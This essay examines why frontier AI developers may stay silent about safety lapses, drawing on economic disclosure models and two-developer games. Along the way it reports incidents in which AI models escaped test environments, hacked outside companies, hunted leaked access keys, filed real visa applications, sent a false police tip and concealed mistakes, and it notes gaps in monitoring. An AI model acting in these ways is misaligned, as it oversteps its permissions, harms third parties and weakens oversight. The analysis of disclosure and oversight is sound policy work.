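# Disclosure of safety lapses as a collective-action problem among frontier AI developers

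## What counts as admitting a safety lapse, and why rivals matter

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. All five have published rules for testing their models for severe risks and for limiting those risks. Sometimes a developer breaks its own rules, botches a safety procedure, or finds that a model has done something nobody asked it to do. Often nobody outside the company knows, and the developer can publish what happened or keep quiet. If a developer that discloses a lapse ends up worse off than one that stays silent about the same thing, every developer has a reason to keep quiet, even about faults that its competitors would want to know about.

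### Safety frameworks and what outsiders can see

The published rules are generally called safety frameworks, though companies use their own names, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Their core is a set of if-then rules. The developer names a level of capability that would make a model dangerous, tests its models against that level, and promises particular safeguards, or a halt, if a model reaches it. *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, has a typical rule on cyberattacks. It applies to a model that can solve, half the time, hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. Before developing such a model, the company must have security good enough to stop most malicious attackers from stealing it. Before releasing it, the company must check the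 identity of anyone who wants to use the model's advanced hacking abilities.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies with a safety framework. Nine set conditions for halting a model's release, and eight set conditions for halting development. The companies began writing these frameworks voluntarily, but California's SB 53 now requires large developers to publish one and comply with it.

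To check compliance with the cyberattack rule, an outsider would need the test results, the date on which the developer got them, and the state of its security on that date. When a developer releases a new model, it publishes at most its own account of these things. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) found that many promises in the twelve documents contained phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate". Such wording also makes it hard to tell afterwards whether a company kept its promise. They scored the documents against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit.

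Google's framework calls for new evaluations whenever an update materially improves performance. According to Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Google updated its Deep Think system, which then scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. When asked about new risk evaluations, a spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on the older model and that the existing evaluations applied. The spokesperson said Google had run further safety evaluations only after a follow-up question. A week later, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own documentation, which suggested that Deep Think had been running on a new model. Only Google can say with confidence whether it followed its framework during that week.

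### Three kinds of lapse

"Safety lapse" covers three different things:

- **A breach of the framework.** A developer releases a model without the safeguards its own rules require. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of this over GPT-5.3-Codex, as Fortune (2026) reported in February; OpenAI disputes it.
- **A process error.** Anthropic accidentally exposed about 8% of a model's chains of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, to the system that hands out rewards in training, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. Developers try to avoid this because a model rewarded for how its reasoning looks may learn to hide what it is doing.
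- **A model incident.** An Anthropic model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US visa form found the real form online and filed 20 incomplete applications, an episode Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, describes.

A noncompliance report is a developer's statement that it did not follow its own framework. Clear examples are scarce. The closest may be Anthropic's admission of a safeguard gap on the platforms where contractors rate its models' answers, which The Next Web covered in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic corrected an earlier risk report, raising its assessment of the risk in February from "very low" to "low". The episode involved a safeguard failure and an error in a published assessment, but it is less clear that Anthropic broke a specific promise.

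An incident can also point to a breach without proving one. In July 2026 OpenAI models under evaluation escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that the models appeared to have reached the "critical" level of danger in OpenAI's framework, at which the company had pledged to pause development. By admitting the break-in, OpenAI did not admit that its models had reached that level.

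Two developers could both report "no incidents" and mean different things, because the word "incident" has no settled definition. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) defines incidents by their effects and includes both events that caused harm and near misses, which could have caused harm but did not. Under US federal guidance of October 2026, as Hoefer explains it, the test is whether an AI agent took significant uninstructed actions that compromised its operator's controls, even if nobody outside the company was affected. Officials processed none of the 20 visa applications, so the episode is at most a near miss by the first definition and probably a full incident by the second.

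Developers' disclosures in 2026 were mostly about model incidents. For example, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026), published in September, describes cases in which models concealed mistakes, hunted for leaked access keys and uploaded files to public websites. What happened after such disclosures is only indirect evidence of what would happen if a developer reported its own noncompliance. If a model breaks into another company's servers, the victim may make it public, while a skipped evaluation is known only to the developer's own staff. A developer can also blame an incident partly on the surprising behaviour of a new technology, but it cannot use that excuse for a promise it chose to break.

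The legal exposure differs too. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains unclear. The law also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", but Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, judged that no AI breakout so far had clearly met that definition. A noncompliance report could well harm a developer more than an incident disclosure of similar gravity, but it could also harm it less, because a missed test with no victim is less newsworthy.

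The incident record is itself incomplete. *Deviant Machines* (2026) borrows the term "dark figure" from criminology, where it refers to offences that never enter the statistics. OpenAI's monitors covered 20% of samples in the training runs behind two of its reported cases, and Anthropic's first scan missed one of four incidents. Developers therefore sometimes fail to disclose incidents because they don't know about them, and a developer that searches harder will have more to disclose than one that barely looks.

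### Who hears the admission

A developer can tell the public, or tell a regulator in confidence, or tell its rivals in confidence. Each choice costs it something different.

A public statement reaches customers, journalists, legislators, litigants and competitors at once. Hoefer points out that a candid report may set out what failed, when the company discovered it and what its engineers knew, details that help prevent the next incident but are just as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) cites evidence from cyber insurance that firms bury forensic findings to avoid creating evidence of negligence, and says there is no reason to expect AI to be different.

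Competitors also read public statements. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory whose warning about a dangerous capability hints at how far its research has progressed, which may lead a rival to speed up. The paper covers warnings about hazards, which need not involve a lapse, but a report that a model hacked its way out of a test environment also hints at the developer's progress.

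A confidential report to a regulator avoids most of the publicity, but it also brings the developer no public credit for honesty. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a company must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of becoming aware of it, and serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment within fifteen. These reports go to the EU's AI Office and national authorities, not to the public, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. The main drawback for the developer is that reporting can lead to enforcement. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in to the AI Office, which found the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation, according to Fischer and Presta.

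A developer that tells rivals about a lapse in confidence avoids revealing it to plaintiffs and the press, but shows competitors its failures and possibly its progress. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body that leading developers founded in 2023, have agreed to share three categories of information. The Future of Life Institute (2025) lists these as exploitable flaws, threats of unauthorised access or manipulation, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. A developer's failure to follow its own framework does not fit neatly into any of these categories.

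Developers may disclose a lapse to more than one audience. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) publicly describes what the company's models did but omits the names of the affected organisations and some details. The company had already briefed the White House and notified each government agency involved.

### Why rivals matter

Suppose two developers make the same mistake and only one discloses it. Customers, recruits and legislators now know of one careless company, and the silent one looks better by comparison. The silent company, like any other developer, can also read the report, check its own systems for the same fault and fix it without damaging its reputation.

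Public trust works the same way. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that one AI developer's carelessness could devastate the whole industry, and that a self-interested firm will spend too little on care because its competitors would bear much of the damage. The same reasoning applies to disclosure, which is a form of care. A developer whose report prevents a disaster elsewhere protects its rivals' business as well as its own, but they owe it nothing in return.

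Disclosing safety lapses is a collective-action problem if a developer loses more than it gains by disclosing, but the benefit to others is large enough that all developers would be better off if all disclosed. The problem is sharpest for unilateral disclosure, where a developer publishes a lapse with no legal duty to do so and no assurance that its rivals will do the same. It is plausible that general disclosure would leave developers better off, because the same kinds of failure have turned up at several companies. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, from the AI governance think tank GovAI, finds that current reporting rules do not reliably spread the lessons of an incident across the industry, so wider disclosure could help.

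The first condition is open to dispute, because a developer may gain as much from candour as it loses, possibly through a better reputation. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave Anthropic its highest overall grade, partly for relatively strong transparency, and Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that companies respond to public ratings when reputation affects their recruitment or their dealings with regulators. But a grade for general transparency is weak evidence about how admitting a particular mistake affects a company's reputation.

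Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examined OpenAI's published investigation of a training error and concluded that it removed 80% of the alarm the error would otherwise have caused. The thorough investigation helped OpenAI, but the 80% figure compares admitting the error with evidence to admitting it without evidence. If OpenAI had said nothing and nobody had found out, the outside reviewer would have felt no alarm.

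The better argument for candour, however, is that somebody may find out, and a developer that expects this has little to gain from waiting. A lapse's exposure risk is the probability that it becomes public even if the developer stays silent. In September 2026 outside researchers reported some 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a long-dormant German wiki, and OpenAI then acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the episode, as SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reported.

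Rivals' behaviour can also change how risky it is for a developer to disclose a lapse. In July, just over a week after OpenAI's admission about Hugging Face, Anthropic revealed that its systems had hacked three outside companies, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic is second major AI company to reveal its systems hacked other* (2026). Perhaps OpenAI's admission made Anthropic's easier, but fear of exposure would explain the timing equally well. Anthropic still faced hard questions. In a follow-up letter, Rep. Casar's office in the US Congress held Anthropic to OpenAI's example, noting that OpenAI had published a full technical report and paused its largest planned training run, and asking whether Anthropic would hold back comparable runs.

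### Penalties for the lapse, for disclosure and for delay

A developer that admits a safety lapse can incur losses from three sources. The penalty for the lapse is what the developer would lose even if the facts came out promptly and honestly. The penalty for delay is the extra loss because they came out late. The disclosure penalty is how much more the developer loses by disclosing the lapse than by staying silent about it, and only this penalty determines whether the developer is better off staying silent.

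The penalty for disclosing a lapse shrinks as exposure becomes more likely. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer loses 10 if it discloses promptly, 25 if outsiders uncover the lapse after months of silence, and nothing if the lapse never comes out. The penalty for the lapse itself is then 10, and the penalty for delay is 15. If the risk of exposure is 20%, a silent developer loses 5 on average, so the penalty for disclosing is 5. At 40%, the average loss from silence is 10 and the disclosure penalty is zero. At 60%, the average loss from silence is 15, so the developer does better by disclosing, even though it still loses 10 and may well feel punished for its honesty.

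Critics often fault companies for disclosing late. After one of OpenAI's agents breached Australia's Medicare statistics portal, Fischer and Presta write, the company waited a month to tell the government and then sent an email to a general public inbox. It later apologised for not sharing preliminary findings sooner. Google took nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. Companies that stay silent risk anger at this kind of conduct, which strengthens the case for disclosing early.

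Delay includes the time a developer takes to detect a lapse and the time it then takes to disclose it, and the developer controls the two in different ways. An Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. According to Hoefer's account, Anthropic detected it in late September and the department learned of it in early October. The police then complained of a delay of roughly two months, most of which had passed before Anthropic noticed the tip. A company with poor monitoring can look slow even if it reports lapses within days of discovering them. OpenAI's new target of publishing straightforward cases within six business days doesn't help with cases it hasn't detected.

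The disclosure penalty is much harder to observe than the other two, because measuring it requires comparing a developer that disclosed a lapse with one that had the same lapse and said nothing. There is no public record of the second developer's lapse unless it comes out later, and by then the developer is also penalized for the delay. The known cases therefore make silence look more damaging to a developer than it usually is.

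## Economic models of disclosure and silence

Economists have worked out when a company gains by keeping quiet. They started from a 1981 result that a company with something to hide cannot gain from silence.

### The unravelling argument

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, describes a monopolist that sells apples in boxes holding anywhere from zero to 100. The monopolist knows how many apples are in each box, and buyers know that it knows. It may leave a box unlabeled, but any label it uses must be true. If a label promises at least six apples, buyers conclude that the box holds exactly six, because the monopolist could have promised more and charged more if the box held more. By the same reasoning, they conclude that an unlabeled box is empty. The monopolist can do no better than to label every box with the true number.

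Economists use the term "unravelling" for the process in which companies disclose checkable information because audiences assume the worst of any that withhold it. Suppose five developers have had zero, one, two, three and four safety lapses this year. Each can prove its number, and outsiders know the five numbers but not which developer has which. Outsiders first assume that any silent developer has had the average number, two. The developers with zero and one look better if they publish, so they do. The remaining three average three lapses, so the one with two publishes. The last two average 3.5, so the one with three publishes as well. Only the developer with four lapses is still silent, and outsiders can work out its number.

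Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved the same thing for a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and may conceal any of them but not misreport them. Buyers respond with "extreme skepticism", assuming that anything withheld is very unfavourable, so the salesman's best reply is to reveal everything. Milgrom also considered buyers who can take in only a few facts. The salesman then reports the most favourable ones, and buyers assume that everything left out is no better than the worst fact reported. A developer that picks a few results out of hundreds of safety tests for a public summary is in a similar position.

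Grossman was interested in laws that force sellers to disclose. If unravelling works, a law against lying is enough, and a disclosure duty (a legal requirement to report specified facts) adds nothing. Frontier developers would then have no collective-action problem to solve, because customers and officials would already assume the worst about a silent developer.

The argument assumes that disclosure costs nothing, that anyone can check it afterwards, and that the audience knows the seller has the information. Grossman's examples, such as a diamond seller stating a weight that the buyer can check on a scale, fit these assumptions well. But a patient cannot verify a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, and a developer's claim that its models are safe is closer to the doctor's claim than to the diamond seller's. Milgrom pointed out that buyers must be able to verify each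 fact and also the statement "I have reported everything I know."

### Why silence survives

The argument can fail when disclosure is costly. In Robert Verrecchia's 1983 model, which Zhu (2015) summarises in *Discretionary Disclosure*, this cost creates a threshold of quality, and a manager releases information above it and withholds information below it.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that developers' safety records range evenly from 0 to 100 and that publishing any record leaves a developer 10 points worse off. Every developer with a record below 20 then stays silent, and outsiders rate each of them at the group's average, 10. A developer with a record of 19 would end up at 9 if it published, so it stays silent, whereas one with 21 would end up at 11, so it publishes. Outsiders can no longer assume the worst about a silent developer, because it may have a mediocre record that isn't worth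 publishing.

A disclosure cost, in this sense, is a loss that a developer avoids by staying silent, whatever its customers assume, such as the harm from giving evidence to plaintiffs or technical hints to rivals. If customers think less of a developer because of what it reported, that is a penalty for the lapse rather than a cost of disclosure, because sceptical customers would impose it on a silent developer too.

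Silence also survives if the audience can't tell whether there was anything to disclose. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) asked why managers withhold even information that wouldn't help competitors, such as earnings forecasts. In Dye's model, the reason is that a manager with bad news can pass for one with no news. Jung and Kwon (1988) developed the model further in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*.

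If the same records run from 0 to 100 and publishing is free, but only 75% of developers have measured their own record, those that know theirs is below about 33 stay silent. Half of the silent developers have measured nothing, and their records average 50. The other half are hiding records that average about 17. Outsiders can't tell the two groups apart and rate all of them at 33, so a developer with a record of 30 gains by staying silent. If 96% of developers have measured their records, the cut-off falls to about 17. Silence becomes rarer as outsiders grow surer that developers know their own records, but it disappears only when outsiders are certain.

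Both failures apply to frontier developers, but the audience's uncertainty about whether a lapse occurred is probably the more basic one. Outsiders know that these companies test their models, but not whether a particular test went wrong or was skipped. Developers often don't know either, because their monitoring is incomplete.

Safety lapses also differ from apples in what a company can prove. Unravelling begins when the best companies prove how good they are. A developer can prove that it had a lapse by publishing the logs, but it can't easily prove that it had no others. In the example with five developers, outsiders would read a report of one lapse as "at least one", and the developer that published it might look worse than the ones that said nothing. The developer with a clean record can't prove that it had no lapses either, so no developer goes first and unravelling never starts.

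An independent auditor with full access to a developer's records could supply the missing proof. Grossman suggests warranties as another route when buyers can't check a product's quality but can see it break down. The seller offers a full warranty, and buyers conclude that anyone who offers less is trying to mislead them. A developer could similarly promise to compensate customers if an undisclosed lapse came to light. But such a promise costs little if lapses rarely come to light, so it would be a weak signal in the cases where outsiders most need one.

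Disclosure costs matter most once outsiders already suspect a problem. A developer whose model has visibly attacked another company can't appear to have nothing to report, but it may still withhold details that would help a plaintiff.

### A game between two developers

In the models so far, a single company decides what to tell an audience. A simple game shows what changes when a rival also has a lapse. The numbers below are invented for illustration, and nobody has measured the real ones.

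Two developers each have a lapse that outsiders don't know about. A developer that discloses alone loses 6. If both disclose, each loses only 2, because neither looks unusually careless. Each disclosure is worth 3 to the other developer, which can learn from it. A developer that stays silent loses 10 if the lapse comes out, which happens with probability p, the exposure risk. One developer's results are then:

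| | Rival discloses | Rival stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer discloses** | 3 − 2 = 1 | −6 |
| **Developer stays silent** | 3 − 10p | −10p |

At an exposure risk of 10%, a developer does better by staying silent whatever its rival does. If the rival is silent, the developer loses 1 on average by staying silent and 6 by disclosing. If the rival discloses, the developer gains 2 by staying silent and 1 by disclosing. So both stay silent and each loses 1, although each would have gained 1 if both had disclosed. This is a prisoner's dilemma, the standard example of a collective-action problem.

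At 40%, the developer's best choice depends on its rival. If the rival is silent, the developer loses 4 by staying silent and 6 by disclosing, so it stays silent. If the rival discloses, the developer gains 1 by disclosing and loses 1 by staying silent, so it discloses. This is an assurance game, in which each party prefers to cooperate only if the other does. Mutual disclosure and mutual silence are both stable outcomes.

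At 70%, disclosure is better whatever the rival does, because silence costs 7 on average.

The disclosure penalty is 2 − 10p for a developer whose rival discloses and 6 − 10p for one whose rival doesn't. The boundaries lie where this penalty reaches zero, at 20% and 60%. At those points, the average loss from exposure equals the loss from disclosing together (2) and alone (6), respectively.

The benefit of 3 doesn't appear in either boundary because a developer receives it whenever its rival discloses, whether or not it discloses too. The benefit therefore doesn't affect the developer's own choice, but it does determine whether the two developers have a collective-action problem. At an exposure risk of 10%, if each disclosure were worth less than 1 to the other developer, both would be better off if both stayed silent than if both disclosed. They would then have no collective-action problem,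 though the public might still lose from their silence.

People who write about AI competition often use the prisoner's dilemma. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark built from game-theory scenarios, includes one in which two AI companies negotiate an informal standard for preventing abuse of their models. If both are strict, each does reasonably well. If only one is strict, its most lucrative risky customers move to the other, and the strict company gets its worst result. If both are lax, serious incidents and heavy regulation become likely, but each company still does better than if it had been strict alone. The scenario is invented, so it isn't evidence that real developers have these payoffs. Whether developers face a prisoner's dilemma over disclosure is an open question.

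In an assurance game, developers need confidence in each other more than they need enforcement. At an exposure risk of 40%, a developer should disclose if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to do so. That threshold rises to 75% at an exposure risk of 30% and falls to 25% at a risk of 50%. A developer could even disclose first, provided its rival follows soon enough for the two to share the attention. In a prisoner's dilemma, disclosing first would only hurt the developer. A rival that promised to follow would do better by breaking its promise, so an agreement without penalties would achieve little.

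Repeated dealings can sometimes sustain cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma, because each side can punish the other for cheating. This is harder with safety lapses, because a developer that sees no report from its rival can't tell whether the rival broke the agreement or had nothing to report, the same problem as in Dye's 1985 model. A developer that discloses also risks doing so alone, since its rival may have no lapse to report.

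The game assumes that disclosure does a company less harm when others disclose too. *Industry-Wide Disclosure Dynamics* (Dye and Sridharan, 1995) gives two examples that fit this assumption. After Citibank reported the level of default on its Third World loans, other banks made similar announcements. After Chambers Development took a write-off related to its waste-disposal arrangements, other waste companies did the same. The later companies may have expected a milder reaction because they weren't alone. But investors may also have guessed that the other banks had bad loans. In that case, silence would have become more harmful to those banks, even if disclosure was no less harmful than before.

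The game also assumes a fixed risk of exposure, but a rival's disclosure may well raise it, because journalists and researchers who read about a fault at one developer will look for it at others. Suppose the risk is 10% while both developers are silent but 30% for a silent developer whose rival has disclosed. That developer now gets 0 from silence and 1 from disclosure, so it discloses. This turns the prisoner's dilemma, which assumed a fixed 10% risk, into an assurance game.

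### Fines on silence

A fine could change the game where exposure is unlikely. Suppose the risk of exposure is 10% and the law fines a developer only if it stayed silent and the lapse then came out. Without the fine, the expected loss from silence is 1. Disclosure becomes the better reply to a rival that discloses once that loss exceeds 2, which requires a fine above 10 and creates the assurance game. For disclosure to be better even when the rival is silent, the expected loss must exceed 6, which requires a fine above 50, or more than five times the damage from exposure itself.

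Better detection greatly reduces the fine needed to make disclosure the better choice in every case. If the exposure risk rises from 10% to 20%, a fine above 20 is enough, and at 30%, a fine above 10 is enough. Smaller fines are also more credible. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* lists "judgment-proofness", its term for a firm having too few assets to cover its liabilities, among the reasons that companies take too little care. This shortage of assets effectively caps what the firm can lose, so a fine above that cap deters no more than a fine equal to it.

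The effect of a fine also depends on what triggers it. If the law fines the lapse itself, however it becomes known, developers that disclose must pay too. With a 10% exposure risk and a fine of 10 for any known lapse, a developer that discloses alone loses 16, while a silent one loses 2 on average. The disclosure penalty rises from 5 to 14. A fine meant to improve safety would then make developers more secretive, unless it came with a safe harbour, a legal promise to reduce or waive penalties for those who report promptly.

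*Optimal Disclosure Decisions When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure* (Dye, 2015) shows that compensating victims of silence can also backfire. In this later model, someone selling an asset may have private information about its value. If the seller withholds it, an investigator may find out, and the seller must then pay the buyer damages in proportion to how much the buyer overpaid. Over a wide range of values, larger damages lead sellers to disclose less often. Buyers will pay more for an asset whose seller says nothing, because they expect compensation if the seller turns out to have hidden something, and the higher price makes silence more attractive. Better detection has the same effect.

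A fine paid to the state avoids this problem, since customers gain nothing from it. But in the model, expected damages smaller than the overpayment don't affect whether a given seller prefers to withhold at a given price. A fine that takes back only part of the gain from silence therefore doesn't change the choice. In the game between two developers, a developer whose rival is silent saves 5 by not disclosing. A 10% chance of a fine of 50 also costs 5 on average, so at that probability the fine has to be larger than 50.

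### When a warning tells a rival too much

One drawback of disclosure is that a safety warning may spur on a rival, and Ding models when this happens. In the model, a laboratory has verifiable evidence of a dangerous capability. A public warning lets defenders act, for example by patching vulnerable software. But dangerous findings are more common in advanced projects, so a rival may take the warning as a sign that the laboratory's project is advanced and accelerate its own, perhaps by bringing forward a training run.

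The model uses these quantities:

- **b** is the laboratory's private return from a warning. It includes the lower risk of an accident that would hurt the laboratory itself, plus any outside reward.
- **K_L** and **K_H** are what the laboratory loses if the rival accelerates. K_L applies to a less advanced laboratory and K_H to an advanced one. K_H is larger because an advanced laboratory has a lead to lose.
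- **q** is the probability that a laboratory with a dangerous finding is advanced.
- **u** is the rival's break-even belief. The rival gains by accelerating only if it thinks the chance that the sender is advanced is above u.
- **C** is the highest possible cost of preparing a warning, which includes validating the evidence and removing sensitive details. Each laboratory's cost is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and C.

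The break-even belief u depends on how much the rival would gain and lose by accelerating. In one of Ding's examples, the gain is 10 against an advanced laboratory and zero against a less advanced one. Accelerating also lowers the rival's payoff by 3, and by another 3 if it knows that the hazard is real. A rival that knows this would therefore accelerate only if it were at least 60% confident that the sender is advanced. Ding also assumes that without a warning the rival would keep to its planned pace.

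Let x be the probability that the rival accelerates after a warning. A laboratory warns if its preparation cost is below b minus its expected loss from acceleration. The share of less advanced laboratories that warn is therefore (b − K_L·x) ÷ C, and the share of advanced ones is (b − K_H·x) ÷ C. Advanced laboratories lose more from acceleration, so they warn less often whenever x is above zero.

If q is no higher than u, the rival never accelerates, because even a random dangerous finding wouldn't convince it that the sender is advanced enough. If q is higher than u, the rival accelerates with probability b divided by a threshold, or always if b is above the threshold. The threshold is:

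K_H + (1 − q) × u × (K_H − K_L) ÷ (q − u)

With q = 0.6, u = 0.4, K_L = 1, K_H = 3 and C = 10, the threshold is 3 + (0.4 × 0.4 × 2 ÷ 0.2), or 4.6. With b at 2.3, an advanced laboratory would never warn if the rival always accelerated, because it would lose 3 by warning and gain at most 2.3. Every warning would then come from a less advanced laboratory, so the rival would have no reason to accelerate. If the rival never accelerated, both types would warn equally often. There would then be a 60% chance that a warning came from an advanced laboratory, so the rival would want to accelerate. In the only stable outcome, the rival accelerates after half of warnings and is indifferent between accelerating and not.

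The table compares this case with one in which a subsidy or some other reward raises b to 3.68.

| | b = 2.3 | b = 3.68 |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced laboratories that warn | 8% | 12.8% |
| Less advanced laboratories that warn | 18% | 28.8% |
| Warnings after which the rival accelerates | 50% | 80% |
| Rival's belief that the sender of a warning is advanced | 40% | 40% |
| Dangerous findings that lead to a warning and then to acceleration | 6% | 15.4% |

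Raising the reward by 60% produces 60% more warnings but more than two and a half times as many accelerations by the rival. The rival's belief about how advanced a warning laboratory is doesn't change. Larger rewards draw in more advanced laboratories, which would normally make a warning more alarming, but the rival's more frequent acceleration deters just enough of them from warning to cancel the effect. An official who checked only whether warnings were accurate and whether the mix of senders had changed would think that the reward had no competitive side effects. The belief stays exactly constant only because the model has one rival with one break-even point. Ding finds that if rivals' costs vary, the belief rises somewhat, but warnings and accelerations still increase together.

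Subsidies can make the world less safe in this model. If a laboratory's only reward for warning is a lower risk of an accident that would hurt it too, its voluntary warnings must reduce the total risk, because it wouldn't otherwise accept the drawbacks of warning. Outside rewards, such as publicity and legal safe harbours, remove that guarantee. In Ding's numerical example, which uses somewhat different values from those above, warnings reduce the probability of an accident most when b is about 2.5. The reduction is smaller when b is 4, and warnings increase the risk when b is above 4.95. A subsidy helps only if the laboratory's own stake in avoiding accidents is small enough that it would otherwise warn too rarely.

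Laboratories report more when they can also do so confidentially. Suppose a laboratory can warn defenders privately. The rival never hears of the warning, but fewer defenders learn of the danger, so the return is lower. In the example where b is 2.3, let the return from a private report be 2. Advanced laboratories then split between the two channels, while less advanced ones continue to warn in public. The rival now accelerates after only 10% of public warnings. At any higher rate, every advanced laboratory would report privately, and public warnings would no longer give the rival a reason to accelerate. Total reporting rises from 8% to 20% among advanced laboratories and from 18% to 22% among the others. With Ding's own numbers, where b is 4, adding a private channel makes the reduction in accident risk more than six times as large.

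If b is lower than K_L, there is a second possible outcome, in which no laboratory warns because the rival would assume that any warning came from an advanced laboratory and would accelerate. Ding argues that the rival's assumption is unreasonable, because less advanced laboratories have more to gain from breaking the silence. Real competitors may not reason this carefully.

There is some evidence that AI developers react to news of each other's progress. OpenAI began a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question in mathematics, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. The closest match to a safety warning is Anthropic's announcement in April 2026 that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. OpenAI's chief executive called the presentation "fear-based marketing", which suggests that at least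 one rival saw it as an advertisement for Anthropic's technology. But the announcement also included benchmark results, so OpenAI didn't need to infer anything from the warning. Ding also notes that no one can tell from public records whether the announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule.

### From warnings to admissions of fault

An admission of fault could affect a rival quite differently from a warning, and Ding's model fits some lapses better than others. The Hugging Face break-in showed what OpenAI's models could do, so a rival might well have concluded that it was behind. If a developer admits that it skipped a test before a launch, a rival mostly learns that the developer was in a hurry. An error in a training procedure may suggest that the developer is disorganised, which gives competitors little reason for alarm.

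If lapses of some kind are mostly a sign of weakness, q falls below u and the rival never accelerates. Fear of a race then deters no one, and with b at 2.3 and C at 10, 23% of each type report. The developer may still worry that the rival will quote its disclosure to customers, but the model does not include this.

The private return b is also likely to be smaller for an admission than for a warning about vulnerable software. Such a warning lets thousands of defenders fix the software, and some of that protection benefits the sender. If a developer admits that it missed an evaluation deadline, outsiders have little to fix. Most of the developer's return would come from avoiding later exposure, a risk that the laboratory in Ding's model does not face. Adding that risk to the model would probably have much the same effect as raising b, with more reports and more acceleration, except that exposure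 would also inform the rival.

Finally, the model has one sender and one rival, and the rival has nothing to disclose. It therefore can't produce an assurance game, in which one developer's admission makes the next one's easier. In the two-developer game, both developers can disclose, but neither learns anything about the other's progress. If an incident reveals impressive capabilities, a rival might respond to the admission both by disclosing a similar incident and by speeding up.

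### Predictions that could be checked

No single theory covers all of this. Verrecchia's *Essays on Disclosure* (2001) describes the field as a collection of stylised models, each examining "some small piece of the overall disclosure puzzle". These models make different predictions, but with only a handful of frontier developers, any test of them will be rough.

If unravelling occurs, outsiders should think less of developers that report nothing. Insurers, for instance, should charge a silent developer at least as much as one that has reported several moderate lapses. Laboratory experiments can test more directly whether people treat silence as a bad sign.

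If developers stay silent because of disclosure costs, the lapses they volunteer should be milder than the ones outsiders uncover, and legal protection for those who report should bring more serious lapses into the open. If they stay silent because outsiders are unsure whether they know about their own lapses, disclosure should increase when outsiders become more certain that they do, for example after a rule requires developers to monitor and log what their models do. Jung and Kwon predict that when investors learn bad news from another source, managers who had been withholding information may release it to show that things aren't as bad as people fear. A developer that produces a detailed and fairly reassuring account within days of a leak probably had much of the information already.

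The two-developer game predicts that disclosures will cluster if exposure risk is in the middle range. In a prisoner's dilemma, a rival's disclosure should not affect a developer's decision to disclose. Clusters alone don't prove that developers are reassured by each other's candour, because a disclosure also shows journalists where to look next. The content of the later reports would help to distinguish these explanations. Developers that disclose the same fault as a rival may expect to be found out anyway. If they disclose unrelated faults that nobody was looking for, a better explanation is that disclosure does them less harm when others have disclosed too.

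Ding predicts that, among laboratories with dangerous findings, the advanced ones will warn less often. Testing this requires access to unpublished findings, such as confidential evaluation logs held by an oversight body. The model also implies that a rival will accelerate more often after a compulsory report than after a voluntary one with the same content, because advanced laboratories can't stay silent when reporting is compulsory. In the worked example with b at 2.3, the rival accelerates after half of voluntary warnings but would accelerate after every compulsory one. To detect this, researchers would have to compare the rival's actions with its earlier schedules for computing power and releases. They would also have to exclude defensive moves. For example, a week after Anthropic's announcement about Mythos Preview, OpenAI expanded a programme that gives trusted users access to its models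 for cybersecurity work, but that alone wouldn't count as acceleration.

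## Experiments on how people judge admission and silence

Unravelling works only if audiences treat silence as bad news. Economists have tested whether they do, by paying volunteers to play a simplified disclosure game. Psychologists have studied how people react when someone confesses before anyone else reveals what they did.

### Guessing what a silent sender is hiding

The best-known version of the game comes from *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021). One player, the sender, privately sees a whole number from 1 to 5, each equally likely, and either shows it to a second player, the receiver, or stays silent. The sender can't lie. The receiver then guesses the number.

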